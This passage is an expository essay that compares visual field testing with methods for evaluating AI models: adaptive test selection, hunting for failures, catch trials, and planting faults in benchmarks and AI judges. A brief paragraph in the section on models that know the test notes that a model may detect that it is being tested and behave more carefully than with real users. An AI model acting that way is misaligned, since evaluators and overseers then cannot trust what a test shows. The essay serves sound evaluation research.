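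An evaluator could also compare a model only with others of the same size or release date, as a clinic compares a patient with others of the same age. This would help a developer find out whether something went wrong in training, but a small model can be normal for its size and still be unfit for the job. Similarly, an 80-year-old whose visual field is normal for that age may not see well enough to drive.

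Comparing each score with the model's own average requires no outside group and makes a local weakness easy to see. But like the correction for a cataract, it hides a weakness that affects everything. A model that scored 35% on all four kinds of office work would show no local weakness. Percentages also depend on both ability and difficulty, so the 31-point gap might only mean that the questions about drug clashes were harder. Comparing ability levels would reduce this problem if the suite has questions at several levels of difficulty for each kind of task.

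## Choosing the next test from earlier results

A fixed grid tests the same points in every patient, regardless of their earlier answers. If a patient misses three lights close together and sees everything else, an examiner choosing by hand would put the next lights around those three. Researchers have automated this choice for eye tests, and others have used similar mathematics to choose test questions for AI models. The tests that best measure a model's overall performance are usually not the ones that find the most failures, so the best choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

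### Perimeters that follow up a suspect point

Some perimeters already use a simple rule to add test points near abnormal results. In *Linking Multi-Modal MRI to Clinical Measures of Visual Field Loss After Stroke*, Beh, McGraw and colleagues (2022) used such a perimeter to test four people who had lost part of their visual field after a stroke. The machine started with a set pattern of points and added the neighbouring points wherever the threshold was more than 6 decibels from normal for the patient's age. Each eye needed between 39 and 168 points, and a test took about eight minutes, or longer if the loss was severe.

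The rule reacts only to points the machine has already tested, so if the whole starting pattern looks normal, the machine adds no new points. Beh and colleagues warn that the method can miss subtle defects and small areas of remaining vision.

In *Targeted perimetry for mapping the shape of glaucomatous arcuate scotomata*, Marín-Franch, King and Swanson (2025) used knowledge of the disease to decide where to start testing. Because the arc-shaped scotomas of glaucoma follow nerve fibres to the optic disc, their program first showed lights at 75 fixed points on three circles around the natural blind spot. If the patient missed a cluster of lights, the program traced the scotoma outwards in stages of 4 degrees. At each stage it added points along and on both sides of the fibres' expected path to find where the patient began to see again.

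The results depended heavily on the brightness of the lights. The program made each light a fixed amount brighter than a healthy eye should need. With a margin of 1 decibel, it reported arc-shaped defects in healthy young eyes. Blood vessels cast small shadows on the retina, so a healthy person can miss a faint light there, and the program then looked for further misses along an arc. A margin of 5 decibels kept false alarms below 5% of points. With that margin, the researchers found scotomas in 16 of 26 eyes of people with glaucoma. They followed up 15 of the affected areas, and all 15 were arcs.

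An evaluator who follows up on a model's failures runs a similar risk. If the first failures come from faulty marking, more questions marked the same way will produce more failures, and the marking error will look like a large gap in the model's abilities.

### Where one more light would be most informative

MEDTEG, the algorithm by Jones (2025), also considers gaps between points that look normal. It chooses each new position in four steps.

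The algorithm first lists candidates for the next test location. To do this, it divides the visual field into cells, one for each tested point, so that each cell contains everything closer to that point than to any other. The candidates are the corners where three or more cells meet, which lie in the middle of the gaps between tested points even when the grid has become irregular.

The computer then predicts the threshold at each candidate. For every tested point, it already has a probability for each possible threshold, and it averages these probabilities over the candidate's neighbours. It gives more weight to a neighbour if the candidate, once tested, would take over more of that neighbour's cell.

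The algorithm then calculates how much one more answer would reduce the uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible thresholds and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. To keep the numbers simple, suppose a position can only be normal or blind. If two neighbours are each 95% likely to be normal, the prediction for a candidate halfway between them is also 95%, and its entropy is 0.29 bits. If one neighbour is 95% likely to be normal and the other 95% likely to be blind, the prediction is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. Candidates at the edge of a scotoma therefore have high entropy.

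The next position to test should have high entropy, and the patient's answer there should also be informative. Suppose the patient would press the button 95% of the time if the uncertain position were normal and 2% of the time if it were blind. One light would then remove 0.79 bits of uncertainty on average. If the patient's answers there were erratic, and the figures were 60% and 40%, it would remove only 0.03 bits. A rule that always chose the position with the highest entropy could keep returning to a place where each test removed almost no uncertainty.

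Finally, MEDTEG multiplies the expected drop in entropy by the area A of the cell that the candidate would have, and by an optional weight ω between 0 and 1:

score = ω × E(ΔH) × A.

Suppose a light at the edge of a scotoma would remove 0.9 bits of uncertainty, but its cell covers only 9 square degrees because earlier lights were placed close by. Its score is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Another candidate, in a sparsely tested part of the field, would remove 0.3 bits, but its cell covers 36 square degrees, so its score is 10.8 and MEDTEG tests it next. A doctor who cared less about that part of the field could give it a weight of 0.7, which would lower its score to 7.6, and MEDTEG would test the edge of the scotoma instead.

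If the algorithm ignored area, it could spend the whole test on one edge. Jones compared MEDTEG with a simpler rule that always tests where the threshold changes most between neighbours. The two placed their first few points similarly around a small scotoma, but the simpler rule kept adding points at the edge of the deepest loss and hardly explored the rest of the field.

All of the evidence for MEDTEG comes from simulated patients. Jones ran each of four situations 200 times:

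- A simulated patient had three adjacent bad points near the centre of the 24-2 grid. MEDTEG put nearly all of five extra points in or around the scotoma. A follow-up with the 10-2 grid would have used 68 points, only about 15 of them in the damaged area.
- Another had lost the upper or lower half of the field. Starting from 10 points, MEDTEG placed about 50% more points in the seeing half than in the blind half.
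- In a third, the weights came from a retinal scan showing where damage was likely. With a correct scan, more than three-quarters of 14 new points fell in the scotoma. With a noisy scan that someone had flipped left to right by mistake, about a fifth did.
- In the last, a child stopped paying attention after a random number of points. MEDTEG gave a more accurate map than points drawn at random from the 24-2 grid if the child stopped early, and an equally accurate one if the child lasted almost to the end.

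The last comparison uses a rather weak baseline, since a clinic could also put the points of a fixed grid in a sensible order. The simulated patients were also simpler than real ones, who answer less consistently where their sight is damaged. Jones describes the simulations as illustrations and says that only a study of real patients could show a benefit. Such a study would probably have to add points in batches, because a patient might otherwise guess where the next light will appear.

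Individual grids also make results harder to compare. Clinics track a patient over the years using averages calculated on a standard grid, and those averages no longer apply if the points change from visit to visit. Similarly, if two AI models answer different questions, an evaluator cannot compare their raw scores and has to adjust them with a statistical model.

### Mapping a model's mathematics

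*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes a similar loop for AI models, called ACE. The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as integral calculus or graph colouring, and to write and check about 109 tasks for each capability. A text encoder turned each capability's description into an embedding of 512 numbers, which the researchers compressed to two, giving the capability a position on a flat map.

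To predict the scores of untested capabilities, ACE uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at one point from the scores at nearby points and calculates how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that scores at nearby points are correlated. A common choice for the correlation between two points at distance d is

ρ = exp(−d² / 2l²),

where l sets how quickly the correlation fades. With a single tested point, the prediction has a simple form. If scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and the tested capability scored y, then

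prediction = m + ρ(y − m), uncertainty = s√(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the mean is 60%, the standard deviation is 20 points, and a model scores 90% on integral calculus. For a nearby capability with a correlation of 0.8, the prediction is 84%, give or take 12 points. For a distant capability with a correlation of 0.1, it is 63%, give or take almost 20 points, so the integral calculus score is very little help in predicting it.

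Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next capability to test. One picks the capability with the most uncertain prediction. The other picks the capability whose testing would most reduce the average uncertainty across all untested capabilities. This averaging serves the same purpose as area in MEDTEG. The prediction for a capability far from all the others may be very uncertain, but testing that capability would reveal little about the rest.

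ACE's rules differ from MEDTEG in how they respond to a failure. When two neighbouring points have conflicting thresholds, MEDTEG's estimate for the gap between them becomes less certain. In a standard Gaussian process, uncertainty depends on which points the evaluator has tested, not on their scores. An unexpectedly bad score therefore doesn't lead to more tests nearby unless it changes the estimate of how quickly the correlation fades. ACE's rules spread tests efficiently over the map, but they don't trace the edge of a weakness.

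The researchers tried both rules on OpenAI's o3-mini. They set aside half of the 78 capabilities to check the predictions, started with two of the others, and added more one at a time. The prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but averaging reduced the uncertainty faster. In a revised version of the paper, they used 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks. They report coming within 0.01 of exhaustive evaluation, measured by root mean squared error, after testing fewer than half of the capabilities.

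That likely means that testing the remaining capabilities would hardly have improved the predictions. It probably doesn't mean that individual predictions were accurate to 1 percentage point, because with about 27 tasks per capability, a measured score of 70% is itself uncertain by nearly 9 points.

A smooth map can also hide an isolated weakness. In the original study, Llama 3.1 70B scored between 53% and 79% on six capabilities in discrete mathematics, but 1% on a seventh, Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. If the evaluator had not tested that capability and had predicted its score from its neighbours, the prediction would have been far too high. The other four models listed scored between 2% and 17% on Stirling numbers, so they may share the weakness, or the tasks may be faulty. The researchers checked 180 tasks by hand and found only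 1 wrong solution among the 159 that o4-mini had approved, but their sample did not include Stirling numbers.

### Estimating an average from a few questions

An evaluator who needs only a model's average score can use far fewer tests. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, estimates the average and also searches for failures. It too uses a Gaussian process, but it can learn which questions are close together from the results of other models. Two questions count as close if the same models tend to fail both, even if one is about chemistry and the other about law. For questions that no other model has answered, ProEval uses embeddings of the text.

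The quantity it estimates is

S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx,

where f(x) is the model's error on input x and p(x) is how often that input occurs. At each step, ProEval picks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty about S. As with ACE, the choice doesn't depend on the answers so far, so an evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks and counted how many questions each method needed to estimate the error rate to within 1 percentage point. ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the other methods, and often only one or two when it had other models' results. These counts somewhat understate how many questions an evaluator would need in practice, because counting stops when the estimate first comes within a point of the true error rate, and an evaluator who didn't already know that rate wouldn't know when to stop.

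The researchers also compared the methods on nine benchmarks, using 1% of the questions in each. The table gives the average error over the nine.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 6.7 |
| Random questions, Gaussian process with other models' results | 2.7 |
| Chosen questions, Gaussian process with other models' results | 1.5 |
| Chosen questions, embeddings only, new benchmark and new model | 7.1 |

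Most of the improvement came from knowing how other models had done, and choosing the questions added a smaller gain. Without other models' results, the method was no better than random sampling on average, though it did better on six of the nine benchmarks. Much of the average error comes from one safety benchmark, DICES, where the estimate was off by 26 points. DICES is so small that 1% of its items is only three or four.

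An estimate based on one or two answers therefore mostly reflects what other models did on the benchmark. This works if the new model resembles them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that learning from the wrong models could increase the error up to a hundredfold, so ProEval selects models with similar results and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. But a new model could match the others on every reference benchmark and still have a gap that none of them has, and one or two questions would be unlikely to reveal it.

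### What replaces area

MEDTEG can multiply by area because a square degree of the visual field means the same thing for every patient. Tasks have no natural area, and although an evaluator could measure area on a map of embeddings, distance on such a map may be unrelated to failures (discussed in a later section). ProEval avoids the problem by weighting each group of tasks by how often it occurs under p(x), a stated distribution of inputs.

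Somebody has to choose the distribution, and the choice can hide the most important tasks. Suppose 60% of the requests in the medical practice from the first section concern invoices and 2% concern drug clashes. Another invoice question would remove 0.1 bits of uncertainty, and another drug-clash question would remove 0.9. Multiplying by frequency, as MEDTEG does, gives 0.06 for invoices and 0.018 for drug clashes, so the practice would test invoices again. If it also weighted invoices at 0.2 because mistakes there do little harm, their score would fall to 0.012 and it would test drug clashes next.

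In ProEval's experiments, the distribution was the benchmark's own questions, each counted equally. A kind of task with no questions in the benchmark therefore has a probability of zero, so the system will never choose it, and the estimate can be very precise without covering it. Choosing questions well reduces how many a suite needs to run but doesn't close the suite's coverage gaps.

### Mapping and hunting

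An evaluator can choose tests to map how well a model does across a whole set of tasks, or to hunt for failures by picking tests the model is likely to fail. Hunting finds more failures with the same number of tests, but the share of those tests that the model fails is a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary use.

Suppose a model fails half of the 100 suspicious-looking questions in a pool and 5% of the 900 ordinary ones, so its true failure rate is 9.5%. An evaluator who asks 100 questions at random will find about 10 failures. One who asks only the suspicious questions will find 50 but learn nothing about the other 900. One who asks 50 of each will find about 27 or 28, and can estimate the true rate by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the pool (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%). This correction works only if every kind of question had some chance of being selected.

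When ProEval hunts, it first keeps only the inputs that the Gaussian process marks as likely failures. Among these, it picks the one with the most uncertain prediction, which steers it away from near-copies of questions it has already asked. It can also give likely failures to a language model as examples and ask for a new, harder question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way on school mathematics problems like those in GSM8K and on questions like those in StrategyQA, which require unstated steps of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions. These are the results when the Gaussian process used plain embeddings:

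| Questions | StrategyQA, share failed | GSM8K, share failed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing, picked at random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing, picked by ProEval | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New, without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New, based on likely failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New, based on likely failures, with a set topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Searching existing questions roughly tripled the failures found on StrategyQA and quadrupled them on GSM8K. Writing new questions gave less consistent gains, and on StrategyQA the version with set topics found fewer failures than unguided writing. For the stronger GPT-5, a variant with set topics and tuned embeddings found failures in 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions, versus 5.1% for unguided writing.

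New questions can have wrong answer keys, so a search for failures might count correct answers as wrong. The researchers checked 80 of the questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro's answer key was wrong on 8. The model under test also got 7 of those 8 wrong, and it reached the right answer to the other through bad reasoning. In 5 cases it made the same mistake as the key, so the test counted a failure as a success. The researchers conclude that their failure rates are more likely to be too low than too high, though 8 questions is a small sample.

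People can also look for blind spots, and they can think of tasks that no automatic search would propose. Blind-Spots-Bench consists of questions that people supplied because models got them wrong. A low score on such a collection is partly a result of this selection, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of everyday tasks a model would fail.

### Making the search move on

A method that searches for failures can easily use all its remaining tests on one weakness it has found. Huang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a generator that receives failed problems about counting apples and writes more problems about counting apples. The evaluator collects many failures but learns about only one gap. To avoid this, ProEval can set the topic of a new question separately from the examples it imitates. On StrategyQA, the tradeoff for that variety was the fall from 40.3% to 26.0%.

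*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the budget between two kinds of search. Broad search groups the questions asked so far, shows a language model one typical question from each group, and asks it for a question on a different topic. Local search makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a name or a quantity, to see whether the tested model also fails on similar questions. The language model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to check the reference answers.

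Each question becomes a branch from which further questions can grow. To choose a branch, the program adds a bonus for neglect to the share of failures found there:

score = E/n + β√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of questions grown from the branch, E is how many of them the model failed, N is the number grown from the branch above it, and β sets the size of the bonus. Take β as 1. If one branch has produced 20 failures in 40 questions and another has produced 1 in 4, N is 44 and their scores are 0.81 and 1.22. The program tries the neglected branch, although its failure rate is half as high. If that branch goes on to produce 5 failures in 20 questions, its score falls to 0.70 and the program returns to the richer one, which now scores 0.82.

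Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran the search on 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions it produced. When the search started from MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B failed 86% of the resulting questions, compared with 67% and 46% of those produced by two earlier automatic search methods. Because the search looks for questions that models fail, the 86% is not an estimate of Llama's failure rate on MMLU itself.

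The researchers then sorted the failures into groups. They embedded each question together with a description of what went wrong, so two questions on the same subject could land in different groups if the tested model had made different mistakes. To describe each group, a language model compared typical failures with similar questions the tested model had answered correctly. These pairs help show where a weakness stops, much as a perimetrist looks for the nearest points that a patient can still see.

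| Model | Groups from existing benchmarks | Average size | Groups from the search | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |

For Llama, the search found more groups even though both sources supplied about 240 grouped failures. The number of groups still depends on the sorting method, which left 32% to 51% of the failures ungrouped in the five models for which the paper reports this figure. Some of these may be isolated errors, and others may belong to weaknesses that the search had not yet explored.

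The best way to divide the budget between broad and local search is unclear. Broad search took 27% to 82% of the budget, depending on the model and starting benchmark, and the researchers found no consistent link between this share and the failure rate.

### Whether a failure repeats and how far it extends

Searching for the worst failures tends to exaggerate how bad they are. If a tester measures thousands of inputs, each with some random error, and reports the worst, that input will usually be a bad one that random error has made look even worse. The tester can correct for this by finalizing the list of failures and then testing them again with fresh data.

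Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this step in *Where World Models Break*, a study of world models, which predict what will happen in an environment after a given action. Robots and other programs use these models to compare plans, so a bad prediction can lead to a bad decision. The main test used a simulated task called PushT, in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. The researchers listed 12,016 valid starting arrangements and let each search method try 64 of them per run. They ran every method 64 times and counted the runs that found at least one arrangement with a very large prediction error.

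Random search succeeded in 10.9% of runs, while a method based on a Gaussian process succeeded in 40.6%. The second method chooses the arrangement with the highest μ + βσ, where μ is the predicted error and σ is the uncertainty of the prediction. With β at 2, an arrangement with predicted error 1.0 and uncertainty 0.3 scores 1.6, ahead of one with predicted error 1.2 and uncertainty 0.1, which scores 1.4.

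The researchers' own method, BasinLens, succeeded in 54.7% of runs. It combines the same formula with local changes to the worst arrangements found so far, such as moving only the agent's starting position. Its lead over the Gaussian process could be chance (p = 0.061). The threshold for success also exaggerates the differences between the methods. The worst error found in each run averaged 1.57 for BasinLens, 1.55 for the Gaussian process and 1.51 for random search.

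The success rate of random search gives a rough idea of how rare the failures were. If a share q of the arrangements exceeds the threshold, 64 random tries find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁶⁴. Setting this probability to the success rate of 10.9% gives a q of about 0.18%, or around 20 of the 12,016 arrangements. The researchers stress that their list can't be used to estimate how often such failures would occur in use, because nobody knows how often each arrangement would come up.

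Shi and colleagues tested whether failures repeat by rerunning arrangements that BasinLens had picked from a smaller list of 576, using 16 new random seeds (the numbers that set a simulation's chance elements). The average error was 1.31 for the 24 arrangements with complete results and 1.19 for the default starting arrangement. The failures did repeat, but the difference was modest. The researchers did not retest the other search methods' picks, so the result doesn't show that BasinLens finds more reliable failures than those methods do.

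In a separate test on a list of 3,510 arrangements, the researchers measured how far the failures extend. They took the eight worst arrangements, moved one setting at a time to the next value on its scale, and ran the resulting arrangements with new seeds. The average error was 1.25 around the worst arrangements, 0.61 around middling ones and 0.55 around random ones. The worst arrangements therefore lay in wider areas of poor prediction, as the points of a real scotoma do.

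The three tests used different lists, so the study does not follow any one failure from discovery through both checks. Ideally, an evaluator would do that for each reported gap, because the right response depends on the results. A failure that doesn't repeat may need no response. One that repeats at a single input may need only a specific correction, while one that extends to neighbouring inputs needs more tests to find how far it extends.

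More elaborate search methods do not always do better than simpler ones. When only one feature of the arrangement varied, the Gaussian process alone did slightly better than BasinLens. On a small list of arrangements that combined several features, standard BasinLens found one of the worst 5% in 80% of runs, compared with 83% for random search, although two modified versions of BasinLens reached 96%. In four tests on world models of Atari games, where each input was a sequence of similar actions, either random search or the simple formula did best.

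## Testing the evaluation itself: catch trials and planted faults

If a patient looks away from the central mark or presses the button at random, the perimeter still prints a map. To detect these errors, most perimeters include catch trials, in which a careful patient could respond in only one way. AI evaluators can add similar items to a suite. They can also plant faults and count how many the suite detects.

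### Catch trials in the eye clinic

Perimeters use the natural blind spot to check the patient's gaze. The machine locates the blind spot at the start and later shows lights there. A patient who sees one has probably moved the eye, and the machine records a fixation loss.

The machine also counts false positives, which are presses when the patient saw no light. Older programs paused when the patient might expect a light and counted any presses during the pause. The SITA programs instead count presses made when the patient could hardly have been responding to a light. To check for false negatives, the machine shows a light much brighter than the threshold it has measured at that position and records whether the patient misses it.

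According to the National Academies, clinics typically distrust a test with more than 20% fixation losses or 15% false positives. The Academies also mention a limit of 33% for false negatives, but would accept a higher rate if other evidence pointed to severe vision loss. *Impact of Natural Blind Spot Location on Perimetry* used the limits of Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a Boston hospital, which are 33% for fixation losses and 20% each for false positives and false negatives. Sood, Czanner and colleagues (2021), in *Standard automated perimetry using size III and size V stimuli*, rejected a test if false positives and false negatives together exceeded 25%.

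These limits have little evidence behind them. In *False Positive Responses in Standard Automated Perimetry*, Heijl, Patella and colleagues (2021) say they chose the 33% limit arbitrarily in the 1980s to filter tests for a database of healthy eyes. They later proposed a 15% limit for false positives because higher rates were uncommon, not because they had found tests above that limit to be unreliable.

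Their own data suggest that false positives usually matter little. They analysed results from 125 people with glaucoma or suspected glaucoma, who took three versions of the test twice within two weeks. When a patient's false positive rate rose by 10 percentage points between visits, average sensitivity across the grid rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 decibels. In severe glaucoma, the rise was 1.1 to 2.0 decibels, probably because patients who see fewer of the lights have more chances to press by mistake. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee a reliable map either. One map showed the abnormally high sensitivity typical of a patient who presses too often, although the machine had recorded no false positives.

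False negatives depend more on the disease than on the patient's attention. Where sight is damaged, the frequency-of-seeing curve is so shallow that even a perfectly reliable patient can miss a light 6 decibels brighter than the threshold. Bengtsson and Hoste (2008), in *Rate of false positive answers is the only reliable reliability parameter*, advise ignoring false negatives in patients with visual field loss.

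Fixation losses can result from a badly located blind spot. *The value of visual field testing in the era of advanced imaging* describes a patient who had 0% fixation losses with the machine's smallest light, 5% with the standard light and 100% with the largest. In *Factors Associated With Visual Field Testing Reliability in Children With Glaucoma*, 97.5% of 634 tests met the limit for false positives and 95.1% met the limit for false negatives, but only 53.8% met the limit for fixation losses.

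The number of catch trials is often too small for a precise estimate. According to *Fundus-controlled perimetry (microperimetry)*, microperimetry shows a light in the blind spot about once a minute, so a five-minute test would contain about five of these trials. If a patient's true rate of fixation loss is 40%, there is about a 34% chance that five trials will record no more than one loss, and a clinic that accepts rates up to 20% would then accept the test.

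### Repeating the eye test

A second test can reveal errors that catch trials miss. The National Academies report that repeated measurements at a healthy point typically have a standard deviation of 1 decibel, compared with 6 decibels at a damaged point with a threshold of 10 to 15 decibels. A damaged point that measures 12 decibels today could easily measure 6 or 18 next week without any change in the eye.

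Rui, Montesano and colleagues (2021), in *Improving event-based progression analysis in glaucomatous visual fields*, tested 90 eyes with glaucoma six times within 60 days. Where the threshold was below 15 decibels, ordinary variation extended past the bottom of the machine's scale, so the test could not distinguish further loss from chance. In advanced glaucoma, only about 26 of the 52 points they analysed could show worsening.

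Rui and colleagues discarded each patient's first test as practice. In *Influence of learning effect on reliability parameters and global indices*, Tiwari, Aishwarya and Bhale (2018) tested 30 patients three times in a week, and the average false positive rate fell from 11.1% to 6.1% and then to 2.4%. The average shortfall in sensitivity also shrank from 10.1 to 3.1 decibels, although glaucoma does not get better in a week. Among healthy people taking the test for the first time, two versions wrongly flagged 32% and 39%, according to a study described in Review of Optometry's *High False-Positive Rate Found in Perimetry-Naïve Patients*.

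### Catch trials for AI models

| Check in perimetry | What else can cause a bad result | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Lights in the natural blind spot | A wrongly located blind spot | Questions with essential information removed |
| Presses when no light was visible | A patient eager to respond | Questions with no correct answer |
| Misses of bright lights | Damaged vision | Very easy questions |
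| A second test | Practice | Repeated runs |

If a patient's gaze wanders during a visual field test, the light tests the wrong part of the field. Similarly, an AI test item can measure something other than the skill it is labeled with, for example if a model picks the right option because the wrong ones look odd. An evaluator can check for this by deleting the question and leaving only the answer options. A model that still scores well above chance must be using clues in the options or remembering the item.

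Questions with no correct answer show how readily a model invents one. *To See or To Please* used blank images for this purpose. But a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on such a test, so the evaluator also needs very easy questions that the model should answer. Both kinds take little effort to add, and a suite can include hundreds of them, whereas a patient has time for only a few catch trials.

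A failure on an easy question suggests a problem with the test conditions, such as an answer in the wrong format, but some problems appear only on harder tasks. In *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), seven models wrote chip designs from written specifications. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, GPT-5 solved 28 of 60 tasks and came fifth. Eight days later, with a limit of 16,384, it solved 43 and came first. At the lower limit, three models used up their tokens on some tasks before producing any usable code. A few other conditions changed between the runs, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Easy questions might not have revealed the problem, because a model needs fewer tokens to answer them.

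Repeated runs measure how much a score varies by chance. For the Anthropic models in Bhadra's study, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.9 to 2.5 points on a scale of 100. If two models with that much variation each take the test once, their scores must differ by about 5 to 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Repeating the test does not reveal an error that is the same every time, such as a wrong answer key.

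### Models that know the test

A patient gains little from remembering an earlier eye test, because the lights appear in an unpredictable order. But an AI model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, so a high score may reflect memorisation. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Repeated runs won't reveal either problem if it affects every run in the same way.

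Catch trials are particularly easy for a model to recognise, since few real users send a blank image and ask what is in it. Developers may also have trained the model on published examples. An evaluator can make catch trials less obvious by hiding them in ordinary work. For example, the medical practice from the first section could ask the model for an appointment date from a letter that doesn't mention one.

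Bhadra kept the tests that decide the scores private and put a unique code in each task description. If a model later produces that code when working on something else, its developers probably trained it on the description. Producing the code during the task is not evidence of such training, because the code is in the prompt.

### Errors in answer keys and graders

A perimeter records a button press directly, but an AI evaluator usually has to decide whether an answer is right. Mistakes at this stage, such as wrong answer keys for some of ProEval's generated questions, can distort a model's score.

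Bhadra found a faulty reference solution in RTLLM, a widely used benchmark of 50 chip designs. The solution, a division circuit, failed the benchmark's own test and gave a wrong result for 123 divided by 123. Bhadra ran it in only one simulator, so running it in a second would be a useful check.

A grader can also be stricter than its users realise. In Bhadra's own suite, the models failed 185 times on the 60 design tasks. In 99 of those failures, the code checker stopped at warnings, mostly about mismatched number widths, without finding a definite error. Bhadra defends failing code for these warnings because professional chip designers often have to remove them. But the ranking then measures tidy code as well as working designs, and nobody has tested how many of the 99 designs would have worked.

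### Planting blind spots in image models

An evaluator can find out what an evaluation misses by planting faults at known places in a model and checking whether the evaluation detects them. Every eye already has one such fault, the natural blind spot, and a map with a test point there should show a scotoma. Even this check can fail. In the patient whose fixation losses ranged from 0% to 100%, a grid point near the blind spot showed no vision with the smallest light but some vision with the larger ones. AI models have no natural blind spot at a known place, so evaluators have to create one.

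In 2022, Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in image models with SpotCheck, which tests methods for finding groups of images that a model gets wrong. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained models to detect whether each picture contained a square. To plant a blind spot, they mislabeled all the training pictures of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained models were right about 99% of the time outside the blind spots and almost never inside them. Because the researchers knew every blind spot in each model, they could count both the ones a method missed and the ones it wrongly reported.

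The researchers made 100 combinations of pictures and models, with one to three blind spots in each model, and tried four discovery methods, each of which could return up to ten groups of images. A blind spot counted as found if the groups with at least 80% of their images inside it together covered at least 80% of it. They then planted blind spots such as "elephants with people" in models trained on real photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

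| Method | Blind spots found, simple shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot (the researchers' own) | 88% | 48% |

All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots as the number in a model rose from one to three. Many failures occurred because a method merged several blind spots into one group. Earlier studies had mostly tested models with a single planted blind spot, but a real model may have many. Three of the four methods were also worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots. On the simple shapes, only 2% to 9% of the groups the methods reported were false alarms.

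Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) report in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* that their method, which groups errors that arise from similar training examples, outperformed earlier methods on SpotCheck.

### Planting faults in correct chip designs

Bhadra's audit applies the same idea to benchmarks using mutation testing, an established way of checking software tests. The audit makes one small change to a correct chip design, such as inverting an output or turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", then runs the benchmark's test on the altered design. If the design still passes, the test has missed the fault and would probably also miss a similar mistake by an AI model. Bhadra requires each test to catch at least 95% of the changes.

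The audit first revealed problems in Bhadra's own suite. In an early version, all 60 tests appeared to meet the requirement, but the program had left out 72 changes that Bhadra had judged harmless. When Bhadra ran them, the tests caught 36 of them, so at least half did affect the design. The program had also counted changes that stopped the code from compiling, and some that only a separate mathematical check had caught. After both corrections, 46 of the 60 tests met the requirement.

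Another error could have produced a perfect score without any testing. If the private test files were missing, every altered design failed for that reason, and the program reported catching 100% of the changes. The corrected program first confirms that the unaltered design passes.

Bhadra then audited RTLLM. Of its 50 designs, 46 passed their own tests in the open-source simulator and could be audited. For 33 of these (72%), the test caught fewer than 95% of the changes. The median was 74%, and 13 tests caught everything. The lowest scores tended to come from the larger designs, where a small number of changes can't explain them.

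Three tests caught none of the planted faults. One was for an adder, and it accepted a circuit with the sum inverted. The program could make only that one change to the design, but missing it is enough to show that the test does not properly check the sum. Another test missed ten changes, all of the same kind, so its 0% detection rate applies to a narrow class of faults.

The comparison between the two suites is not quite fair, because Bhadra revised ten tests to meet the 95% requirement, which RTLLM's developers had never seen. Before those revisions, the ten tests had a median of 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74%.

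Bhadra could not audit CVDP, a chip-design benchmark from Nvidia, because the method requires a correct design to alter and Nvidia withholds the solutions to keep them out of training data. An evaluator could keep its solutions secret and still allow such an audit by giving an independent auditor private access.

### Planting faults for automatic judges

Language models often judge answers that have no single correct form. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, each with two sets of instructions, on diagrams used in software design, which show the things a system deals with and how they are related. The model reads a description of the system, such as a library, and lists what is wrong with the diagram. The researchers made 547 faulty diagrams by planting one fault in each, using 11 kinds of fault in all.

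The judges caught 82.4% of the faults overall. They caught 97.8% of the added details that belonged to an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of the cases where a necessary detail was missing. The overall rate therefore depends on how many faults of each kind the researchers planted.

A judge that complains about everything will also catch most planted faults. To check for this, experts reviewed 428 complaints that the judges had made about ten unaltered diagrams.

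| Judge | Planted faults caught | Complaints about unaltered diagrams that experts upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex look equally good in the first column, but nearly two-thirds of GPT-5 mini's complaints were unfounded. Across the six combinations of model and instructions, the two measures had a correlation of 0.62, which could easily be due to chance with so few cases. The experts' verdicts are also uncertain, because two reviewers initially agreed on only 65% of the complaints.

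### What a catch rate means

Suppose an engineer checks the medical practice's suite by making 50 faulty versions of the model, each with one known defect, such as swapping the day and month in dates or leaving tax out of invoices. The suite flags 45 of them, a catch rate of 90%.

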